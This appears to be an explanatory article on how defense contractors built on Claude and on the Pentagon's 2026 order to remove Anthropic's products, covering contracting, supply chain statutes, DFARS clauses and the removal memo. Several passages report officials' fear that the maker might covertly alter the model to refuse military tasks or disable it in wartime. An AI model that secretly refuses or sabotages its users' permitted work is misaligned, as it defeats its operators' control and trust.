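# Defense contractors that built on Claude and the Pentagon's 2026 order to remove it

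## Claude in defense contractors' products before the ban

Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text to read and write prose and code. From 2024, American defense and intelligence agencies used Claude, mainly through software they bought from other companies. The largest of these customers was the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In March 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. It also told companies to stop using them on Pentagon contracts and to certify that they had stopped. How much work this required of each company depended on which parts of its business used Claude.

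### How the Pentagon contracts for software

The Pentagon buys through its components, which are the military services, agencies and commands. Each contract has a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change and administer it. A program manager or a general may want a change, but it binds the supplier only once the contracting officer makes it.

The prime contractor is the company that signs the contract with the government. It usually hires subcontractors, which may hire subcontractors of their own. The Pentagon has no contract with these subcontractors, so the prime copies the clauses the government requires into its own subcontracts. Contractors call this flow-down. An integrator is a prime or subcontractor that builds other companies' software into a system it delivers.

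Anthropic began working for the Pentagon in 2024 as a subcontractor of Palantir, a data analytics company, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). It did not sign an agreement directly with the Pentagon until 2025.

### From the model's maker to a military user

Delivering an AI model's answer to a military analyst commonly involves three companies. The maker licenses the model. A cloud provider runs it on servers that the government has cleared for the data in question. An integrator's software sends text to the model through a programming interface and shows the reply in the integrator's own product, where the analyst may never see the model's name.

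Under the arrangement that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024, Palantir put the Claude 3 and 3.5 models into its AI Platform, software that lets an organization run language models over its own data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud infrastructure and SageMaker, its managed service for running models. The system ran in a Palantir environment accredited at Impact Level 6 on the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. Level 6 allows information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

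The security approval, or authorization, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) covered only two Claude versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, and only within one AWS service in AWS's government regions. It did not extend to newer versions. The cloud providers and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations before each new model went into use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts in Anthropic's suit against the government. An integrator therefore could not replace Claude with a competitor's model just by changing a line of code.

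According to the same ruling, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that Pentagon users typed. Its usage policy, the list of things customers agree not to do with Claude, bound the Pentagon's platform partners by contract, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Anthropic therefore could not remove Claude from these systems, and whoever hosted or integrated the model had to do it.

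### How Claude entered defense work

Claude became available on GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work, in the summer of 2024, and on Palantir's platform that November. Working through established contractors made sense for a young company because, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), firms that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start in bringing AI to agencies. Palantir already had the accredited environment that secret data required.

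In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, versions of the model made for national security customers and supplied through partner platforms. Anthropic announced them publicly that June. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), they refused less often than other Claude models when given classified material, and they were better at reading intelligence documents, at languages that matter to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that some ran in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

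The approvals for unclassified work came at about the same time. AWS announced on 23 May 2025 that Claude could handle data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 and at FedRAMP High, the top tier of the government-wide security review for cloud services. Anthropic announced it on 11 June, and the court dates the authorization to June. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

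In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The agreement was an "other transaction", a legal form that falls outside many of the ordinary procurement rules. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling, as Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) acknowledges. But as late as March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors with classified work therefore had no rival model already running on those systems to switch to.

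Palantir had the most prominent partner platform. Palantir and Anthropic advertised the Claude-based version of Palantir's AI Platform for processing large volumes of data quickly, finding patterns and trends, reviewing and preparing documents, and helping officials make time-sensitive decisions. By mid-2025, defense users routinely used Claude on classified networks. Palantir also used Claude in Maven, its intelligence and targeting system for the military, where replacing the model became a separate project in 2026.

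Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call models from several makers, instead gave contractors components to build with. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), agencies, defense contractors and approved partners could use Claude there through the ordinary AWS interfaces. They could connect it to their own document collections, set limits on its output and build agents (programs in which the model carries out a series of steps) to process controlled unclassified information. A company could thus have Claude in a product for the Pentagon while its account and bills were with Amazon. Google Cloud's Vertex AI offered similar access at FedRAMP High and Impact Level 2, the Pentagon's level for its least sensitive data.

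An unnamed source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift through intelligence reports, identifying patterns, summarizing findings and bringing up relevant information faster than a human analyst could. Anthropic's list of uses also includes modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

### Three ways to depend on a model

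Contractors depend on Claude most directly when it is built into a product that the government has bought, such as Palantir's platform or an agent that a small subcontractor built on Bedrock. The software calls Claude every time it runs, so removing Claude disables some function until another model is in place, and the replacement has to pass its own tests and authorizations. Prompts and settings that an integrator tuned to one model may also behave differently with another.

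Staff can also use Claude for contract work, such as writing code for a radar program or drafting a report that the Pentagon is paying for. If the delivered product contains no model, changing tools is fairly easy. But the work done with Claude remains in the product, and it is hard to say whether that counts as using Claude. The district court noted that contractors supplied products "created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees" as well as products with Claude inside. In a brief to the same court, trade associations for government contractors complained that their members had no clear guidance for cases where "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded into their offerings." The associations were arguing against the ban and had reason to stress the trouble it caused, but the problem was real because few companies had kept records of which lines of code a model had helped write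 before anyone asked for them.

Other companies, or other parts of the same company, used Claude only for business unrelated to the Pentagon, such as commercial products, marketing, and internal paperwork. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered these uses outside the ban. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he interpreted the Pentagon's letter to Anthropic as covering only Claude's use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers reached a compatible view, and the company said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

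The Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules, known as DFARS, already contained a similar distinction in its definition of information technology for supply chain cases. The definition includes equipment that a contractor uses under a contract requiring its use, or requiring its use "to a significant extent" in performing a service or furnishing a product. It excludes equipment a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract." A model inside a delivered system is therefore included, while a marketing department's chatbot is excluded. A coding assistant is harder to classify because the work may rely on it heavily even though no contract is likely to name it.

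A single firm could be in all three positions at once, and exposure could differ greatly between firms. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one model vendor for any portion of its work. The company made this estimate within days of the ban, and it covered Lockheed's own work rather than that of its many suppliers.

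Even before its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted its systems to depend less on particular parts. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, told program managers buying AI to insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for a third party to connect new components without the prime contractor's help. Such a design would make replacing a model much cheaper. The ban came seven weeks later, and most contractors had to work with the systems they already had.

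### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

In the same memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon bought AI services. The demand had grown out of talks with Anthropic in the fall of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. In those talks, the Pentagon asked that it, its contractors and its subcontractors be allowed to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, where a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. The outcome mattered to integrators because they could keep a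 promise of any lawful use only if their model supplier's terms allowed it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military would not "let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. He also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned Claude's use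 in a military operation. Michael feared that a company with such views might alter its model in advance to suit them. The California court found nothing in the record to support that fear, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. But a month later, two of three judges at a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

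Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He also disputed Parnell's premise about surveillance, because the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. The two sides were therefore further apart than they appeared from their public statements, because Parnell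 spoke of surveillance that the law already forbids, while Amodei also wanted to rule out some that it permits. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition. President Trump announced the ban the next afternoon, before Hegseth's deadline expired.

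## 27 February to 5 March 2026: the ban and the two laws behind it

Hegseth posted his own order on X at 5:14 p.m. on 27 February, 87 minutes after Trump's announcement. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and wrote that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and had given the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. Hegseth extended the ban to private companies and included business unrelated to defense.

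Nobody could have carried out the whole post as written. Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but the Pentagon got Claude through Palantir and the cloud providers, which are military contractors and would have had to drop Anthropic that evening. Google and AWS, which both sell to the Pentagon, each own at least 10 percent of Anthropic, according to the company's *Petition for Review* (2026).

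Hegseth cited no law in the post. The government's lawyers later conceded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California that no statute supported the commercial ban, and they asked the court to assume that he had not meant it literally. The Pentagon never withdrew the ban, and at a hearing in March its lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it. The court pointed out that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly giving no new work to companies that ignored it. A contractor could therefore find the ban too risky to disobey even if it was fairly sure the ban was unlawful. Several law firms had already sent clients alerts suggesting that they reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

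### The letters of 3 March

The formal designation came in two letters dated 3 March, which Anthropic received on 4 March. In one letter, Hegseth relied on Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a law about military purchasing. In the other, he relied on Section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies across the government. Both letters made almost the same findings: that using Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk, that excluding them was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

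Both letters took effect immediately and covered every Anthropic product, not just Claude, but only within Pentagon purchasing. The Section 3252 letter applied to purchases for national security systems. The Section 4713 letter applied to a much wider range of purchases and remains in force until the Secretary changes or ends it in writing. Neither repeated the ban on "any commercial activity." In *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Mayer Brown told contractors they could keep commercial relationships with Anthropic and use its products outside their defense work.

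Hegseth used two overlapping laws, and contractors had to follow both because the challenges to them went to different courts. A court could strike down one designation while the other stayed in force. This happened when the California court ruled against the Section 3252 letter in August and an appeals court in Washington upheld the Section 4713 letter in September.

Hegseth sent his letter to Anthropic, not to its customers. ACT | The App Association (2026), a trade group, said in its brief in the Washington case that its counsel knew of no citation for the Section 4713 determination in the Federal Register or any other official publication. Anthropic attached the letter to the petition it filed on 9 March, so contractors could look there for the Pentagon's decision.

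### Section 3252: national security systems

Congress passed the original version of Section 3252 after concluding in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. Only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force hold the power it grants. The current text in the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, requires the secretary to consult procurement or other relevant officials, make written findings on necessity and less intrusive measures, and notify congressional committees.

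Until December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer before taking these steps. The two officials had to conclude, based on an intelligence assessment, that the risk to a system was "significant." Congress removed that requirement, although the DFARS rules still call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

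Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a covered system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it "or otherwise subvert" it. This can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, and the purpose must be to spy on the system, disrupt it or degrade it. Congress did not define "adversary." In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

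"Covered system" means a national security system. This includes systems used for intelligence, secret codes or commanding forces; equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; systems critical to carrying out a military or intelligence mission; and systems that the government keeps classified. A contractor may run such a system. The law also covers information technology bought to go into one of these systems, if tampering with that technology could put the system at risk. Palantir's platform on a secret network clearly falls within the law, but a program that tracks stock in a base gift shop almost certainly does not.

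Under this power, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that fails a qualification standard, exclude one whose bid scores too badly on supply chain risk, or keep a supplier out of subcontracts. The last matters most for contractors. The contracting officer can refuse consent to a subcontract with Anthropic, or direct "a contractor for a covered system" to exclude Anthropic from consideration for one. The section does not let the Secretary tell a contractor whom to deal with on its other work.

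The secretary may also keep the reasons for an exclusion secret if he finds in writing that disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. If he does, neither the Government Accountability Office (which hears protests over federal contract awards) nor a federal court can review the action in a bid protest. A company whose bid failed because its product contained a banned supplier's model might then have no way to contest the decision. In Anthropic's case, the secrecy ended when the government filed its entire record on the public docket.

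### The two DFARS clauses and the exception for incidental equipment

Section 3252 applies to contractors through two standard DFARS clauses. The Pentagon includes the first, 252.239-7017, "Notice of Supply Chain Risk," in solicitations, its invitations to bid. The clause does not require bidders to do anything, but is a warning that the government may use Section 3252 and may consider public and non-public information about a bidder and its supply chain, including intelligence from any source.

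The contract contains clause 252.239-7018, "Supply Chain Risk," which requires the company to "mitigate supply chain risk" in the goods and services it provides to the government. That duty is so general that it gives a company little help in deciding whether to remove a model. Mayer Brown warned that the Pentagon might treat continued use of Anthropic's products on such a contract as a failure to meet the duty, even if no official had told the company to stop.

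Congress limited Section 3252 to competitions and contracts with terms on supply chain risk, so the clause also determines whether the section applies to a contract already under way. If a weapons contract lacked such a clause, the contracting officer would have to change the contract before using Section 3252 to exclude Anthropic from it. Mayer Brown therefore advised contractors to start by searching their contracts for the clause number. FindLaw's copy of the clause cites the statute by its former number, 10 U.S.C. 2339a, so a search for "3252" alone could miss it.

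Clause 7018 repeats the DFARS exception for equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract." If a company buys Claude for all its staff and an engineer sometimes uses it to edit a report on a radar program, the company has a good argument that the exception applies because it acquired Claude for its general business. The argument is much weaker if the company bought the subscriptions for the radar team and charged them to the radar contract. Lawyers could also dispute whether a subscription to a model is "equipment," although the same definition includes software and services in information technology.

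### Section 4713: nearly all information technology

Section 4713 has fewer limits of this kind. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* lets the head of any executive agency use it, and it protects "covered articles" rather than national security systems. These articles include all information technology (expressly including cloud services), telecommunications, and the processing of controlled unclassified information on government or private systems. They also include any hardware, software or service with "embedded or incidental information technology."

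The word "incidental" therefore excludes equipment from the DFARS clause but brings products under Section 4713. Both statutes take their basic definition of information technology from the same part of the U.S. Code. That definition contains the exception for incidental equipment, so a contractor could try to rely on the exception under Section 4713 too. But a product containing Claude would still count as a covered article, because it is software with embedded information technology.

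Both laws define supply chain risk to include sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. The definitions differ in who poses the risk and in the general words at the end of each list.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may act | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
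| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what aim | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Nearly all information technology, and the information on it |
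| Who can be told to exclude a supplier | "a contractor for a covered system" | "a contractor" |

Section 4713 was the easier law for the Pentagon to use. It refers to a "person," which Anthropic certainly is, while Section 3252 refers to an "adversary," an odd description of a San Francisco company that has passed an 18-month security vetting. Section 4713's "manipulate" may also be a weaker word than Section 3252's "subvert." If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse certain military tasks and told nobody, it could be said to have manipulated the model even if it meant no harm to the United States. Yet Michael argued from the Section 3252 definition in his memo justifying the designation. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk. That is hard to reconcile with the text, since a restriction written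 into a contract for the customer to read is not much like sabotage.

Anthropic (2026) argued in its brief to the appeals court that Section 4713 is also narrow. It read the definition as covering only hidden, deliberately hostile acts, and cited a Senate report that described the threat as "hostile nation states and other bad actors." Congress had in mind Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity vendor, and Chinese telecommunications companies. This history shows what worried Congress in 2018, but Congress wrote "any person" in the new law after using "adversary" in the earlier one, which counts against limiting the section to foreign enemies. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued soon after Hegseth's post that the designation went beyond what the statute authorized, though it accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

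Congress required more procedure under Section 4713 to offset its wider reach. An agency normally needs a joint recommendation from its acquisition and information chiefs, and must then give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond before deciding. Hegseth skipped the wait by using an exception for urgent national security interests. Anthropic objected that there could hardly be an emergency when the Pentagon planned to go on using Claude for six months. The wait would have given contractors at least another month before the ban took effect, but no official warning, because the law keeps the notice confidential until the agency decides.

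Section 4713 lets an agency give orders similar to those under Section 3252, and also lets it find that a supplier is not a "responsible source," which makes the supplier ineligible for contracts. Anthropic told the court that the designation had in effect debarred it from Pentagon work, both as a prime contractor and as a subcontractor. Ordinary debarment would have been milder for its customers in one respect, because it has exceptions that neither supply chain law has. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the rule against subcontracting with a debarred company applies only above $45,000 and does not cover commercial off-the-shelf items.

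The powers in the two laws concern choosing suppliers, approving subcontracts and excluding sources. Neither law lists an order to remove installed software. The Pentagon nevertheless took a broad view of the ban's effect. In a March court filing that Anthropic quotes, the government stated that "Department contractors may not use [Anthropic's] products while working on Department contracts." The Pentagon's chief information officer turned this view into instructions in the removal order sent out a few days after the letters.

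### Why the Section 4713 letter was not a published exclusion order

The 2018 law also gave the government a more public tool, and contractors' lawyers disagreed about whether the Pentagon had used it. Under Section 1323 of title 41, the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence can each issue an exclusion order, which stops agencies from buying a product, or a removal order, which makes them take it out of their systems. Either order, unlike a Section 4713 action, requires a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from several agencies.

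Clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide procurement rules, requires contractors to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. If an order could affect its supply chain, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry", which need not include an audit, into whether it has supplied the banned product to the government or used it on a contract. If the company finds the product, it must tell the contracting officer within three business days and report within ten on what it is doing about it. Prime contractors must pass the clause down to all their subcontractors.

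Mayer Brown described the Section 4713 letter as an order of this kind and advised contractors that the inquiry and the three-day report applied even without a change to their contracts. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) was less clear, because the associations distinguished Section 4713 actions from exclusion and removal orders but also described clause 52.204-30 as the means of carrying out Section 4713. They said the clause covered anything a company used to perform the contract.

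The statutes support treating the powers in Section 1323 and Section 4713 separately. Different officials can use them, by different procedures, and the U.S. Code lists them separately in its passage on the Council's functions. A duty to check a website for orders also makes little sense for a letter that the government sent only to Anthropic. The letter alone therefore probably did not start the three-day reporting period. A cautious company would probably have made the inquiry anyway, since it cost less than defending a missed report.

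No exclusion or removal order against Anthropic appears to have followed. In its brief, Anthropic wrote only that the designation "could trigger" the process leading to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case updated in mid-November, mentions no such order. Anthropic knew of one public use of the 2018 law, against a Russian-backed Swiss company, and of no earlier designation under Section 4713.

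### A company with three kinds of customer

A hypothetical software company sells to all three markets. Its program for the Pentagon runs on a classified network and uses Claude to summarize intelligence reports, under a contract that includes clause 7018. Its program for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses Claude to search drug applications. It also sells insurers a customer service chatbot that runs on Claude. Its engineers use Claude as a coding assistant, and its marketing staff use it to write advertisements.

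| Use of Claude | 27 February post | Section 3252 letter | Section 4713 letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the Pentagon program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing code for the Pentagon program | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, on the government's reading |
| Inside the FDA program | Yes | No | No |
| Inside the insurers' chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| Writing the company's advertisements | Yes | No | No |

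The post covers all of these uses, because the company is a military contractor and pays for Claude in each of them. This would be true even if the Pentagon accounted for only 1 percent of the company's sales.

The program for intelligence analysts falls under both letters because it is part of a national security system and is also information technology. If the company had built an ordinary scheduling program for a military dental clinic, Section 3252 would probably not apply, but Section 4713 still would. That is the main practical difference between the two laws for a company whose only government customer is the Pentagon.

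It is hard to say whether the two laws cover Claude when a contractor's engineers use it as a coding assistant. Section 3252 covers technology bought "for inclusion in a covered system," and an assistant that helps write a program is not included in the program. The answer could change if the engineers run Claude on the contractor's own classified network, because a system that a contractor operates can itself be a national security system. The government's position was that Section 4713 barred contractors from using Claude at all while working on Pentagon contracts. The statute supports that less clearly than the government suggested, because it is worded to exclude Anthropic from subcontracts, and a company that pays Amazon for access to Claude may have no contract with Anthropic. Still, relying on that argument would be a considerable risk for a small contractor.

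Neither letter applies to the FDA contract. Section 3252 gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies' suppliers, and Hegseth limited the Section 4713 letter to Pentagon purchases, though the head of another agency could make a separate determination under that section. But the company might still lose Claude on this contract, because Trump had ordered every agency to stop using it. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reported that the General Services Administration had removed Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog from which agencies buy commercial products. State Department staff were told to "strip them out as a sub." The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's real partners, with a contract worth millions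 of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the FDA.

Hegseth's post was the only obstacle to using Claude for the insurers' chatbot and the advertisements, and the government later admitted that this part of the post had no basis in law. The company could lawfully keep Claude for both if it separated them from its Pentagon work. That would be simple for the advertisements, but harder for the chatbot if the same engineers maintained it alongside the Pentagon program, with shared code and a single Claude account.

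## The 6 March memo: notice in 30 days, certificates by day 180

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set the timetable for carrying out Hegseth's decision. Her two-page memo, "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems," went to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (which run military operations around the world) and the directors of defense agencies. The memo is dated 6 March 2026, and senior leaders received it on Monday 9 March, according to CBS News, which published it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dates it 5 March. The press counted the 180 days from 6 March, which put the final deadline on 2 September.

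### What Davies ordered

Davies wrote that Anthropic's AI posed "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in all Pentagon systems and networks. She warned that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter." In his memo four days earlier, Michael had warned of a different danger, that Anthropic itself might disable or alter its model during a war. The government later conceded in the California court that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Contractors therefore could not use Davies's reasoning to tell a dangerous use of Claude from a harmless one.

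Components had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks." They also had to take the products off the lists and marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology, so that no office would buy Claude again while another was removing it. Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors on those programs could expect to be contacted first, although such systems tend to be among the slowest to change because any new model must pass security tests before use.

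Davies also applied the prohibition to all contracts with the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military, and told officials to put it "into all current and future contracts." Taken literally, that includes a landscaping company that uses Claude to schedule mowing at an air base. Neither supply chain law supports an order that broad, since even Section 4713 does not cover every purchase the Pentagon makes.

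The order required companies to stop using Anthropic's products on work tied to Pentagon contracts, The Hill reported. Davies did not repeat Hegseth's broader ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

| Who | What they had to do | By |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracting officers | Notify contractors of the restriction | 5 April |
| Components | Remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks | 2 September |
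| Contractors | Stop using the products on Pentagon contracts and certify full compliance | 2 September |

### How 180 days could shrink to 30

Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, reported that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had until day 180 to certify. Day 30 was Easter Sunday, 5 April, so the last working day before the deadline was Friday 3 April. An officer who missed the deadline broke an internal order. The contractor was not at fault, but late notice left it less time to certify, because its own deadline ran from the date of the memo rather than the notice.

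A prime contractor notified on 5 April had 150 days left, and its subcontractors had fewer. Suppose the prime takes 30 days to notify its subcontractors, and they take another 30 to notify their own suppliers, who then find out on 4 June. If the prime wants its subcontractors' certificates 30 days before its own deadline, and they want their suppliers' certificates 30 days before that, the suppliers must sign by 4 July. That gives them 30 days to find Claude, remove it and certify that it is gone.

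Contractors did not always get as much time as the memo allowed. In their April brief, TechNet and the other trade associations told the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon was pressing their members to start "within days or weeks." The associations were arguing for Anthropic, but officials did have a reason to hurry, since they could not report their own systems clear until their suppliers had answered. Davies reissued the memo on 2 April, which moved the final deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) later reported.

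### How a memo to officials comes to bind a company

Davies could give orders to contracting officers but not to companies. A company had to follow the memo only if its contract already required it to or the contracting officer added that requirement. On 5 March, the law firm Polsinelli wrote in *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (National Law Review, 2026) that no "contractually binding exclusion" yet required contractors to give up Anthropic's technology. The memo Davies signed the next day did not by itself create such an exclusion.

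Some contracts already had a clause that could help enforce the removal of Claude. One such clause, 7018, imposes a general duty to mitigate supply chain risk. Clause 52.204-30 is more specific. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026), it bars a company from using an excluded supplier's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, whether or not the government receives them. That wording could cover a coding assistant. But the clause enforces orders under the 2018 supply chain law, and the Section 4713 letter was probably not such an order. Even if it was, the clause has a gap for existing contracts. Mayer Brown (2026) noted in a 2 March alert that a contractor could keep using a supplier that was not under an order when the contractor won the work, although the government could seek a modification to stop it.

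A modification is the surest way to put the restriction into an existing contract. Many contracts for goods and services made to the government's specifications have a "changes" clause, which lets the contracting officer order certain changes without the company's consent. The company must carry out the change, but can ask for an equitable adjustment, which is a fair increase in the price or more time. Under the government's standard terms for commercial products, however, both sides must agree to a change in writing. The Pentagon buys a lot of software on these terms. Those suppliers could refuse to sign the modification or ask for payment to sign it, though the Pentagon could then end the contract or let it expire.

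New contracts were easier for the Pentagon, because it could put the restriction in the solicitation and companies that objected could choose not to bid. TechNet and the other associations said that bidders had to redesign their products without Anthropic's technology or ask for a waiver. In August, National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) advised companies to also watch for "class deviations". These are official departures from the standard procurement rules for a whole group of contracts, and they let an agency add a new clause without waiting for the rules to change.

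A prime that accepts a modification has to pass it down to its subcontractors. If a subcontract already requires the subcontractor to accept whatever the government requires of the prime, a notice may be enough. Otherwise the prime has to negotiate, and a subcontractor with many other customers may want payment for complying.

### When only a letter arrives

In April, General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, sent its suppliers a one-page notice, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026). The company told them to read Davies's memo, review their orders and "take appropriate measures, as needed, to comply," and warned that it might ask them to confirm that they had. It added a disclaimer below the signature that nothing in the notice was "direction or authority to deviate from any of the terms and conditions" of an order. A supplier that replaced Claude because of the notice,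 and then delivered late or went over budget, could hardly claim that General Atomics had agreed to the delay or the extra cost.

A company that has received only a letter can dispute whether it has to act, because the sender may be a program office with no power to change the contract, or the contract may contain neither of the supply chain clauses. McCarter & English's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation*, apparently written before the memo's deadlines became known, advised contractors that a social media post is not a contract modification and that they should get direction in writing rather than rely on a contracting officer's spoken guidance. The Air Force Research Laboratory seems to have recognized the same problem, because its July notice to contractors allowed time for "any necessary modifications to your contract."

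The company can also dispute how much the letter covers. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), the Justice Department told the California court in March that the Section 3252 designation did not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the work in question. The department also said the designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still tell contractors not to use Claude that way, but it would need another basis for the instruction. A company whose engineers used Claude as a coding assistant therefore had good grounds to dispute a letter that cited only Section 3252. Its grounds were weaker if the letter cited Section 4713, because A&O Shearman's lawyers thought an aggressive reading of that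 section and clause 52.204-30 could cover the same engineers.

The third likely dispute is over whether the government must compensate contractors for the change. If the government makes a company change how it performs a contract without issuing a formal modification, the company can claim a "constructive change" and seek the same adjustment it would have received after a formal one. McCarter & English considered the case for this unusually strong because the government had encouraged contractors to adopt commercial AI and had put Claude on an approved list. But the firm warned that to recover its costs, a company would have to tie them to a particular contract, show written direction from the contracting officer and have records made at the time. After an earlier ban on equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, the contractors that got paid had such records, while those that reconstructed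 their costs later mostly got nothing.

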